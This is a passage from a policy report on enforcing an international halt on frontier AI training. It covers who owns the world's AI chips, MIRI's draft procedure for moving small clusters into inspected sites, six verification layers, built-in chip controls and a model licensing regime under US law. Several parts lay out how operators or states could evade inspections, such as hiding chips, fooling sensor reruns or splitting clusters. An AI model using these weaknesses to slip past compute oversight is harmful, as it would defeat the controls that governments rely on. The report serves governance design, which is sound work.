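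Registering the chips in the Chinese rows depends on China's cooperation. Epoch AI counts Chinese owners as a group, with no breakdown by company, so an American agency could not use public data to identify the main owners and contact them. Their share may also change, because in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. The estimate for smuggled chips is so uncertain that the figure in the last row could be between 85% and 92%.

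Even then, 2.6 million H100-equivalents would be missing. Smaller cloud companies probably have most of them. Others belong to businesses that run their own models, to research laboratories, and to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which foreign governments support but companies mostly own. If the same shares held at the end of 2026, when the world may have had 50 million H100-equivalents, about 6.5 million would be missing.

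Registering the chips of the owners at the top of the table first would help much more with stopping today's leading American developers than with finding a hidden project. The first seven companies own 78% of the world's computing power, including nearly all of what those developers use. A group hiding from a halt would look for chips among the other 22%.

### Where concentration helps less

Even a small number of owners can have sites in many countries. An American parent company can tell its staff abroad to shut down a cluster, but a host government that opposed the halt could forbid it. More of the sites could end up abroad if new requirements slowed construction in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to rank ten countries by their appeal as a location for a new AI data center. The United States ranks second,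 but a one-year delay drops it to fifth.

Cloud companies also serve other customers from the same facilities. Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Those customers may include a hospital that analyzes scans and a bank that looks for fraud, and turning off a whole building could harm them. The owner can avoid this by cutting off a single tenant, but only if its records show which chips that tenant is using at the time.

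A halt would also cost the owners a lot of money. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and an order to cut off Anthropic would put that income at risk. Companies this rich can lobby against a law, challenge an order in court and find reasons to delay. But they would find it hard to hide, because they have known addresses, audited accounts and other businesses that a government can penalize. They are therefore more likely to fight a halt openly than to evade it, which is a reason to settle the legal questions before an emergency.

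The five companies' share could also fall. Nvidia said customers other than the hyperscalers led its data center growth in the quarter ending January 2026. It invests in smaller cloud companies partly to avoid depending on a few large buyers. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own rather than rent. If it receives the roughly 600,000 chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026, it will own about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave had at the end of 2025.

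As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's ownership figures ran only to the end of 2025, so there is no direct measure of ownership since then. Spending plans suggest that the largest companies are still buying most of the new hardware. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected in July to make $735–750 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from over $640 billion in their January plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Amazon's capital investments include warehouses.

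The five companies' share of the world's AI computing power can change quickly because most AI chips are new. If the five bought only 60% of the computing power added in 2026, their share would drop from 71% to about 64%. The other owners would then have about 18 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times as many as a year earlier.

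## Bringing the remaining chips into monitored sites

Many of the chips that the five hyperscalers do not own are in large data centers, such as CoreWeave's and xAI's, where inspectors could count them without moving them. Others are in university basements, company server rooms and rented space in other people's buildings. Inspectors could not visit all of those places often, so both MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A would move chips from small sites into bigger ones.

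### The procedure in MIRI's draft

The most detailed procedure is in Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It gives each country 120 days from the start of the agreement to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, list it and bring it into a declared site. The list records the location, type and number of chips, any available serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. Countries send an updated list to the agreement's technical body at least every 90 days.

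Large data centers stay where they are, under the same owners. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored site once it has tamper-evident equipment and enough security to keep anyone from taking chips out. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move to a monitored site. Whether a cluster between those sizes has to move presumably depends on whether its building can be made secure.

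Suppose a university has 200 H100s in a basement. It declares them, and its government gives the technical body at least 14 days' notice before they move to a monitored site. Once the body approves, inspectors may watch the servers leave and arrive, and custody records cover the journey. The university still owns the chips and uses them over the internet, much as cloud customers do. If the university refuses to move them, MIRI suggests the US government could take the chips under its power of eminent domain, which requires fair compensation. Governments could also buy chips outright or attract owners with cheap electricity.

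The receiving sites have to be practical to inspect. The draft's example is a site that a team can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body can make it consolidate them further.

Foreign inspectors would accompany local officials, compare the declared inventory with the chips on the racks, and demand access to suspicious undeclared sites. Broken chips would count as working until an observer certified their destruction. MIRI also proposes sending staff to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile plants. Chips are easier to smuggle than missiles because an H100 fits in a backpack, so guards would have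 to search people as well as vehicles, and inspectors would have to recount the chips from time to time.

### Starting with the largest sites

MIRI's notes on the article also describe a staged version, in which countries would declare and consolidate sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, sites above 10,000 in the next 30, and then smaller sites. An appendix has a faster schedule. The next table compares that schedule with the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the agreement forbids training.

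| Clusters above | Monitored by | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each band's monitoring deadline falls at about the time its smallest clusters could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the same band could finish well before the deadline. The owner of 9,000 H100s could finish such a run in 31 hours, but inspectors might not arrive until day 10. This gap matters less for a halt aimed only at the largest models, because the same cluster would need 21 months to repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run.

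Hiding chips is a more serious risk than a last-minute training run. MIRI acknowledges that staging could give states more opportunities to conceal chips and set up secret data centers. A cluster of 2,000 H100s is about 250 servers, which would fit in a few trucks. A government could reduce the risk by forbidding unapproved moves for clusters of every size from the first day, and staging only the inspections and relocations. MIRI's appendix partly does this by requiring owners of all covered clusters to start reporting on day one. However, its two-year search for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the agreement's text.

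Owners would also have months of warning while governments negotiated. MIRI therefore wants each government to start monitoring its clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. A country with a working registry would already know where most of those clusters are.

### Which sites can be found

The table below gives MIRI's estimates of how easily authorities could find a site. The power figures assume 700 watts for each chip and another 700 watts per chip for the servers and building.

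| H100-equivalents at the site | Power draw | Chance of finding it | Methods MIRI rates very useful for a domestic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide | Satellites, mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably findable | The same |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Uncertain | Reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
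| 100 | 140 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size | Reports, inspections, interviews, sting operations, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Harder still | Reports, sting operations, black-market monitoring, payments to owners |

These are judgments, and nobody has tested them with a real search. The independent evidence is strongest for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares what satellites can see with what companies announced at two sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Both sites were already public, so the comparison can show how well analysts can follow construction at a known address, but it is a much weaker test of whether they could find an undeclared site.

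Public searches also miss a lot of hardware in very large buildings. In early 2025, Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters included roughly 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It covered 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. Google's TPUs are mostly in large data centers, so the gap probably reflects how little Google discloses. An intelligence agency might know about every Google data center and still need the company's records, or a visit, to learn how many chips are inside. Epoch AI has also warned that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A 100-megawatt site can hold about 70,000 H100s, and MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably find sites a seventh that size.

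Electricity records help less when a site makes its own power. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter, reports that xAI installed 27 trailer-mounted turbines for its Colossus 2 expansion. Utility billing records would not show that electricity, but the turbines are easy to see and give off heat. A hidden site beside a power station could be harder to spot. In Plan A's cheating scenario, the Chinese government puts a secret project underneath a hydroelectric plant.

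MIRI expects inspectors to register most of the world's chips quickly because a few large sites hold most of them. It bases this on a curve fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. Since the leading systems now have more than 100,000 chips, a new cluster of a few hundred would not qualify. The estimate for the small clusters that a government would have to move is therefore an extrapolation.

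Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a similar estimate in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He put about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress in large data centers owned by big companies, though he called the figure for the rest a bit uncertain. If he is right, small sites hold about 500,000 of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents. At an average of 100 per site, there would be 5,000 such sites, and a government coalition would have to clear more than 40 a day to finish in 120 days. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

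Kokotajlo also thinks that, for a deal between the United States and China, it matters less whether American officials know where China's chips are than whether Chinese officials do. If smuggled chips are scattered among buyers whom Beijing cannot identify, China might be unable to prove that it is complying even if it wants to. American negotiators would then have to judge whether the missing chips were lost or in a secret project.

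### Plan A's whitesites

Plan A's "whitesites" are the licensed data centers that the United States and China would open to each other's auditors. According to Astral Codex Ten, other auditors would work in the chip factories to make sure new chips went to these sites too.

MIRI wants to stop frontier training, possibly for decades, so inspectors under its draft would mainly have to distinguish training from the use of existing models. Under Plan A, companies would keep training more capable models in monitored whitesites, up to a ceiling that both governments raised together, so auditors would also have to judge whether a new model was about to pass the ceiling. To make this easier, companies would have to publish the research done in their training data centers, while data centers that served customers would stay private.

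Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Its author recently recommended grants to organizations developing it, so he knows the field but also has a reason to be hopeful. Plan A's proponents estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. Even if the actual cost is several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

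The country where the new sites are built also matters under Plan A. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States build some of its new data centers in Mongolia, for example, and that China build some of its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each government could seize the other's sites without attacking the other's home territory. Building abroad would go well beyond consolidation, and it would require a host country that both sides trusted and that was willing to take the risk. He thinks some countries would agree in return for money, access to information about the sites, or part ownership.

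Neither plan would hand the world's existing chips to an international operator, though MIRI's path toward its agreement does include pooled resources, so that countries could share the benefits of AI without each running a full program. An international operator would have less reason than a company to cheat the inspectors, but someone would have to pay for the hardware. At the mid-2025 price of an H100, the 500,000 H100-equivalents in small sites would cost about $15 billion, and all 50 million would cost $1.5 trillion. The actual cost would be lower because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Buying out the small owners is much more realistic than buying out everyone.

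### Six ways to check on the chips

Inspectors can know how many chips a site holds without knowing what those chips are computing. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' reports about their own work cannot replace outside oversight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Each layer would check that work is declared accurately and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites.

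| Layer | How it would check | How ready it was in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of what it runs | Early versions on sale, probably hackable | Parties may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chip |
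| Sensors | Power and other readings show total use, while a trusted cluster reruns samples of declared work | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips | Operators might design data or code to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation | People may lie well |
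| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The layers add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a cheater would escape them all one time in 64. But a team of 30 loyal employees might defeat whistleblowing, interviews and informants. If those three always failed together, the cheater would escape one time in 16. The network taps and sensors could also share a weakness, since both would probably send their data to small computing clusters that each country has to trust.

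Each layer also has to cover every route a cheater might take. Even excellent sensors at declared sites cannot detect an undeclared site, so Baker and colleagues advise designers to look for the part of the system that is easiest to get around.

They outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing has been done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) similarly argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and ease worries about security. Until that work is done, a halt would have to rely mainly on people, including inspectors who can confirm that chips are switched off.

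The six layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is a hundred times lower. Moving small clusters into large sites would help, because the same taps, sensors and staff could then monitor chips from many owners.

### Controls built into chips

If a chip could reliably report what it was running, or block forbidden work, inspectors might be able to leave it where it is. This is the main alternative to consolidation. MIRI accepts that this approach could eventually replace consolidation, but considers consolidation the only feasible option today, short of destroying the chips.

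One building block is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another is Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed test on a company's model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the company. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built versions of Confidential Computing or announced plans to. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute used such technology to run confidential safety tests. All the partners were willing, so the pilot did not test the technology against a determined cheater.

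MIRI bases its timetable on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security. They expected ideal controls, which could withstand capable states trying to cheat undetected, to take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. MIRI knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so it counted the two to five years from that point. Owners would then need up to four more years to replace their chips with secure ones, or one to two years to retrofit the old ones, provided officials were already tracking them. By these estimates, retrofitted controls could be in place between 2028 and 2032, and new chips between 2031 and 2034.

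In 2026 the technology in use was still far from this goal. Nvidia's tracking software, for example, can check where a chip is but cannot switch it off. In July, Kokotajlo was urging engineers to build and test verification devices, including kits that would let existing chips run models but not train them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, describes a first overall design. The design is meant to be checked for flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one or two years is more optimistic than MIRI's, but it concerns equipment for guarded data centers, where verification is easier than on an unguarded chip in someone's home.

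Inspectors would still have to visit scattered chips. Baker and colleagues note that random inspections are needed to detect interference unless the controls are completely tamper-proof. Trust in the manufacturer is also a problem, since Chinese officials would worry about hidden functions in Nvidia's chips, and American officials about Huawei's.

New built-in controls would also be ready only after most of the chips they are meant for had been sold. At the current growth rate, roughly 340 million H100-equivalents will be in use by January 2029. Even if every chip sold from then on had the controls, officials would still have to retrofit the earlier chips or bring them into monitored sites. It therefore makes sense for governments to fund research on built-in controls while planning as if the controls will not be ready.

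### Space, power and chips that are hard to move

The receiving sites would need about 700 megawatts of power to run another 500,000 H100-equivalents, as much as a very large AI data center uses. MIRI acknowledges that governments might have to build extra capacity, which could take longer than finding the chips. Ambition Capital puts the usual construction time at 18 to 36 months, but Meta put up five weatherproof tents of 125,000 square feet each in about three months, at a campus it was already developing. Construction at that speed would fit within MIRI's 120 days if the site had enough electricity.

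A halt would free some electricity by stopping training at the large data centers. The idle chips would still take up rack space, but governments could house the relocated chips in a tent next door and run them on the freed power. They could also store the relocated chips, switched off, in a guarded warehouse and connect them later. This would satisfy inspectors almost immediately, but a university could lose the use of its chips for months and would probably resist unless someone lent it equivalent computing time.

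Many data centers hold AI chips alongside ordinary servers for websites, payments and databases, which makes it harder to tell from power or network readings what the AI chips are doing. MIRI's draft calls for countries to avoid such mixing where they can, though its notes say that separating the equipment might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. For sensitive facilities, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. A company might object to keeping its chips and data in a competitor's building, in which case a neutral host would be useful.

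Some chips are meant to be close to their users. In March 2026, Miller reported in the newsletter *Data Center Richness* that Nvidia was working with Akamai, Comcast, AT&T and T-Mobile to spread chips for running models across their networks. Moving a chip 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to each exchange. Nobody would notice the delay while waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, but it could matter for a factory robot or a live video system. Under MIRI's draft, sites with 16 or fewer H100-equivalents could stay where they are unless their owner linked them into a larger cluster. A phone company with 1,000 small sites on one network might break that rule unintentionally, so the agreement would need a clearer test of when separate sites count as one.

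Military chips may be the hardest to include. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A government will not keep its drones in a data center that foreigners inspect. Most mobile devices presumably have too little computing power to train a large model, so an agreement could exempt chips already installed in vehicles or weapons and count only spare chips and the larger machines at bases.

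Transport could damage chips too. Eight H100s cost about $240,000 at mid-2025 prices, not including the rest of the server. Newer Nvidia racks with 72 chips weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling, which an older receiving site may not have. MIRI's draft does not specify who pays if a server arrives broken. Governments would need to settle this beforehand, because owners have a good reason to delay if they expect no compensation and less reason to pack carefully if they expect full compensation. Inspectors would also need to see every chip reported broken in transit, in case the owner had kept a working one.

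## Licensing large clusters with inspection and suspension terms

A cluster license can give officials the right to stop what the chips are doing, because a company has to accept inspection and suspension as conditions of operating. Neither a registry nor a monitored site gives them that right. A company that thinks a condition is unlawful can sue when the rule first comes out, and the courts can take a year to decide the case while nothing urgent depends on it.

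American courts also accept access more readily when a license requires it than when officials simply demand it. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest lists on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. The Court said it had allowed surprise inspections without a warrant in only four industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it ruled that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organizers, but added that a government can generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, license or registration. Since AI data centers are not among the four industries, a licensing law should specify what inspectors may see and give operators a quick way to object.

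Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, looked for powers the US government could use without a new law. They thought the Defense Production Act, export rules and emergency economic powers were among the most promising, but concluded that a robust tracking and licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

### What American bills have proposed

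The closest thing to a cluster license in an American draft is the hardware permit in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Developers of "high-concern" AI would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, holding a model's weights and deployment. Three randomly chosen officials would have judged each application within 60 days. In an emergency, the president could have suspended permits, limited access to hardware or declared a general moratorium for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it.

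Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." The blogger thezvi (2024), in *RTFB*, was much more favorable but worried about how much discretion officials would have. They would score applicants partly on reputation, so a company that followed every rule could still be refused. He defended the emergency powers, arguing that a president needs some way to stop a dangerous project. The group's later version, described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits instead.

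In December 2024, senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have required data centers that could perform 10^20 operations per second to report to a new office in the Commerce Department. Reaching that threshold takes about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed. The office would also have had the power to block the release of a model, but the bill lapsed.

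The bills of 2026 each contain some parts of a license.

| Bill | Duties before an emergency | Who could stop work, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (March) | The Energy Department reports quarterly on each AI data center and can inspect and subpoena | Construction and upgrades of large sites stop until Congress passes safety and other laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Large developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their models | Homeland Security, after a loss of control or serious harm |
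| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers publish safety plans, and the largest ones admit licensed auditors | Commerce, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | A new agency monitors frontier AI systems | Advanced development pauses until the agency has rules in place |

The moratorium bill has the best inspection power, which congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarizes as a way to verify the data in the quarterly reports. But the bill stops construction and upgrades but not training, so a developer could keep using the chips it already had.

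The Kill Switch Act's trigger is an incident that has already happened, such as one that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. That would suit an emergency response better than a preventive halt. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from sponsors Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes the harshest penalties, with up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty," but it describes no data center license or inspections. The sponsors would therefore need some other law to find out whether companies were obeying their pause.

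None of these bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most carefully drafted suspension power of these bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The secretary of commerce could suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An order could cover all or part of that work, and would extend to modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

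The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new written finding each time.

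These limits protect developers from needlessly long orders, but they make the power hard to use for a long halt. Stopping one developer for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. For five developers, the secretary would need 40 final orders and renewals, and the developers could challenge each one in court. Each order would also require a finding that a particular developer's work posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. A government that wanted a halt as a precaution, or because it had signed a treaty, might be unable to make that finding honestly.

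Two other provisions could hinder a later licensing law. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The bill also lets officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. A halt would need a lower threshold as algorithms improve, though allowing only increases makes sense if the worry is burdening small developers as training runs grow.

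The FRONTIER Act would make it hard for states to fill the gaps, because it would stop them from requiring developers to get approval for training as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets. Those laws center on publishing safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so blocking them would remove little existing licensing.

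### Export permits and rules in Europe and China

The United States could use export permits to extend licensing to clusters abroad. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a Commerce Department draft from March that would require US approval for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. This would give Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers, and on what conditions. Those conditions could include inspection and suspension. But the draft could still change substantially or be shelved.

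The European Union's AI Act regulates models. It places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine the developer for refusing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that the Commission can also update the compute threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. A separate EU energy law applies to data centers. Those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, equivalent to roughly 350 H100s and their servers, have to report their energy use. Officials could use those reports to find sites, but the law gives them no power to stop a training run.

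China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt companies' internal research, which a halt would most need to stop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that a draft of a broader Chinese AI law, like the EU's law, bases extra scrutiny on training compute. Under its telecommunications rules, China also licenses companies that rent out data center capacity, and it could presumably add suspension terms to those licenses.

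### Wording from nuclear and telecommunications licenses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and nuclear materials, already has much of the wording that a cluster license needs. Companies that hold bomb-usable or reactor-grade material must let the NRC inspect the material and the premises "at all reasonable times." Reactor operators must make sure that their staff do not warn others at the plant when an inspector arrives. The NRC can suspend a license immediately if public health or safety requires it, and the licensee can then challenge the order as based on suspicion rather than adequate evidence. In March 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down after it learned of errors in the earthquake calculations for their pipes.

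A telecommunications case shows how one court treated such powers. In 2007, China Telecom's American subsidiary gave the US government written security assurances, and the Federal Communications Commission made the company's license conditional on them. The commission began proceedings against the company in April 2020 and revoked the license in October 2021. A federal appeals court refused to pause the revocation, then upheld it in December 2022, ruling that the company had no right to a live hearing because it had been able to respond in writing.

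The license terms survived, but the commission took 18 months to revoke the license, and a developer could finish several training runs in that time. A cluster license therefore needs a term that allows immediate temporary suspension, separate from the slower revocation process.

### A model license

The table sets out one possible license for the United States. Congress would have to authorize it, and lawmakers could reasonably choose different numbers.

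| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who needs one | Any company that owns, hosts or rents at least 5,000 H100-equivalents, counting all its sites and affiliates. The agency may change the number on 30 days' notice. |
| Permit | The company notifies the agency before building and needs a license before operating. The agency decides within 60 days, using a published checklist. The license covers growth up to a stated size. |
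| Inventory | The company reports changes within a week and can list its current tenants within an hour of a request. |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit every quarter and may also come at any time on two hours' notice. They may count chips and read power, network and job records, but may not copy model weights or customers' data. |
| Shutdown | The company can stop one tenant's work within four hours without cutting off the others, and shows this in a yearly drill. |
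| Grounds | The agency may suspend work to carry out a halt under a statute, a treaty or a presidential emergency declaration, or if the work poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| Scope | Each order names a level: (1) training runs above a stated size; (2) all training and experiments for new frontier models, and internal use of unreleased models for AI research; or (3) all work. |
| Exempt services | The license lists services that continue at levels 1 and 2, with a maximum number of chips for each. |
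| Length | A first order lasts 45 days. The agency may renew it every 90 days for up to a year, and Congress must approve anything longer. |
| Appeal | The agency decides an appeal within 30 days. One named court then reviews the decision quickly, and the work stays stopped unless that court rules otherwise. |
| Compensation | Nothing for the first 45 days, then the actual cost of keeping the chips idle, without lost profits. The government pays full value for any chips it takes. |
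| Penalties | $10 million a day or twice the chips' daily rental value, whichever is greater, and prison for executives who knowingly defy an order. Operating without a license carries the same penalties. |
| Transfer | The agency must approve any sale or change of control. Orders in force bind the new owner, including a lender that takes the chips. |

The threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents is just below the 5,600 allowed in the strictest two-year case of the earlier coverage table. A cluster of that size would have cost about $150 million in mid-2025, so small laboratories would need to register their chips but would not need a license. The threshold in the 2024 Senate bill was ten times higher, and a cluster just below it could have repeated one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about four months.

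An operating license with advance notice of construction is a compromise between requiring approval before construction and reviewing a site only once it is finished. Prior approval would let officials insist on monitoring equipment from the start, but any delay in approval would hold up construction. If review came only at the end, companies could spend billions on a site that never opened. The 2024 model bill would have required a new hardware permit for any substantial addition. Large clusters grow so often that a license with room for growth is more practical, provided the operator reports each delivery.

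The license needs to include a duty to keep shutdown capability because a legal order is of little use if nobody can carry it out selectively. The AI Kill Switch Act would place a similar duty on developers. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a qualifying model, so it could miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale. A cluster license ties the duty to the hardware, regardless of what the tenant earns. It doesn't require a kill switch inside the chip, which the drafters of the Chip Security Act avoided, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

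Level 2 is probably right for a halt that leaves existing models in use. Level 1 would let a developer continue the experiments that account for much of its research and use an unreleased model to improve algorithms around the clock. Level 3 is mainly for sites where the operator has lied or inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

Compensation is the hardest term to set. The FRONTIER Act provides none for suspended developers. The Atomic Energy Act requires just compensation if the government takes over a reactor or recaptures nuclear material in an emergency, but not if it merely suspends a license. The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction. It ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it took from them, but in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment. An operator whose cluster sits idle for years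 could still argue that it is owed compensation, so it seems better to fix a limited payment in advance.

Full compensation could make a long halt unaffordable. If a halt idled half of the computing power that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, paying even $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent, half the typical rent for an H100, would cost the government about $27 billion a year. The same developers have many more chips now. Paying nothing would be cheaper, but it would give every operator a reason to fight the order.

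Fines also have to match the money at stake. Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's deal with xAI is worth up to $41 million a day, so that fine alone might not deter an operator. The bill's maximum of 10 years in prison for willful violations probably would. Penalties for companies that never apply need to be just as high. thezvi noticed that the 2024 model bill made training without requesting a permit a misdemeanor but training after a refusal a felony, which gave companies a reason not to apply.

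### How license terms fail

If a suspension clause is vague, officials are more likely to use it too widely and judges are more likely to strike it down. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria." A company blocked in this way cannot tell what would satisfy the government. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring each order to describe the dangerous activity, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The levels in the model license serve the same purpose, because an operator that knows in advance what "level 2" covers can prepare for it.

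Companies can also split a cluster to stay below the threshold. The 2024 Senate bill counted "physically co-located" machines, so two sites 20 kilometers apart might each have fallen below it even if a fast link joined them. Counting affiliates together helps, but only if the law defines them carefully. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary." Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject this reading, but a developer could spend months arguing for it.

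Inspections announced well in advance would have the same weakness as the Chip Security Act's periodic audits. The two hours' notice in the model license gives a company enough time to let inspectors in, but not enough to move thousands of chips. Inspectors would still have to vary the timing of their visits, since a company could plan around inspections that always came in the first week of a quarter.

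An operator's license does not automatically bind its tenants. If the government ordered a cloud company to stop a training run, the tenant could sue the company for breach of contract or move the run to another provider. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by binding anyone who knows of an order and helps the developer get around it. That would cover a cloud company that had received a copy of the order, but not a reseller that had never heard of it. The model license therefore requires large tenants to hold their own licenses and operators to put matching terms in every contract, including those with resellers.

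A court can block a suspension. In September 2020, the Trump administration used emergency economic powers to order the Chinese-owned apps WeChat and TikTok out of American app stores. Federal judges blocked both orders before they took effect, the WeChat order because of users' free speech rights and the TikTok order because the emergency law exempts the exchange of information. In 2024, Congress passed a law specifically about such apps, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. An AI developer could make similar free speech arguments about training a model, and the government would have a much better chance of defeating them if it acted under a law specifically about AI training.

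Courts can block even a specific law. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would keep courts from reviewing most challenges to a provisional order, but a developer could still argue that section 8 is unconstitutional. It would be prudent to write the license so that each term can stand without the others. If a judge blocked the suspension clause, operators would still have to admit inspectors and report their tenants, so officials would at least know what work was continuing.

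### A cloud company with a frontier developer as its tenant

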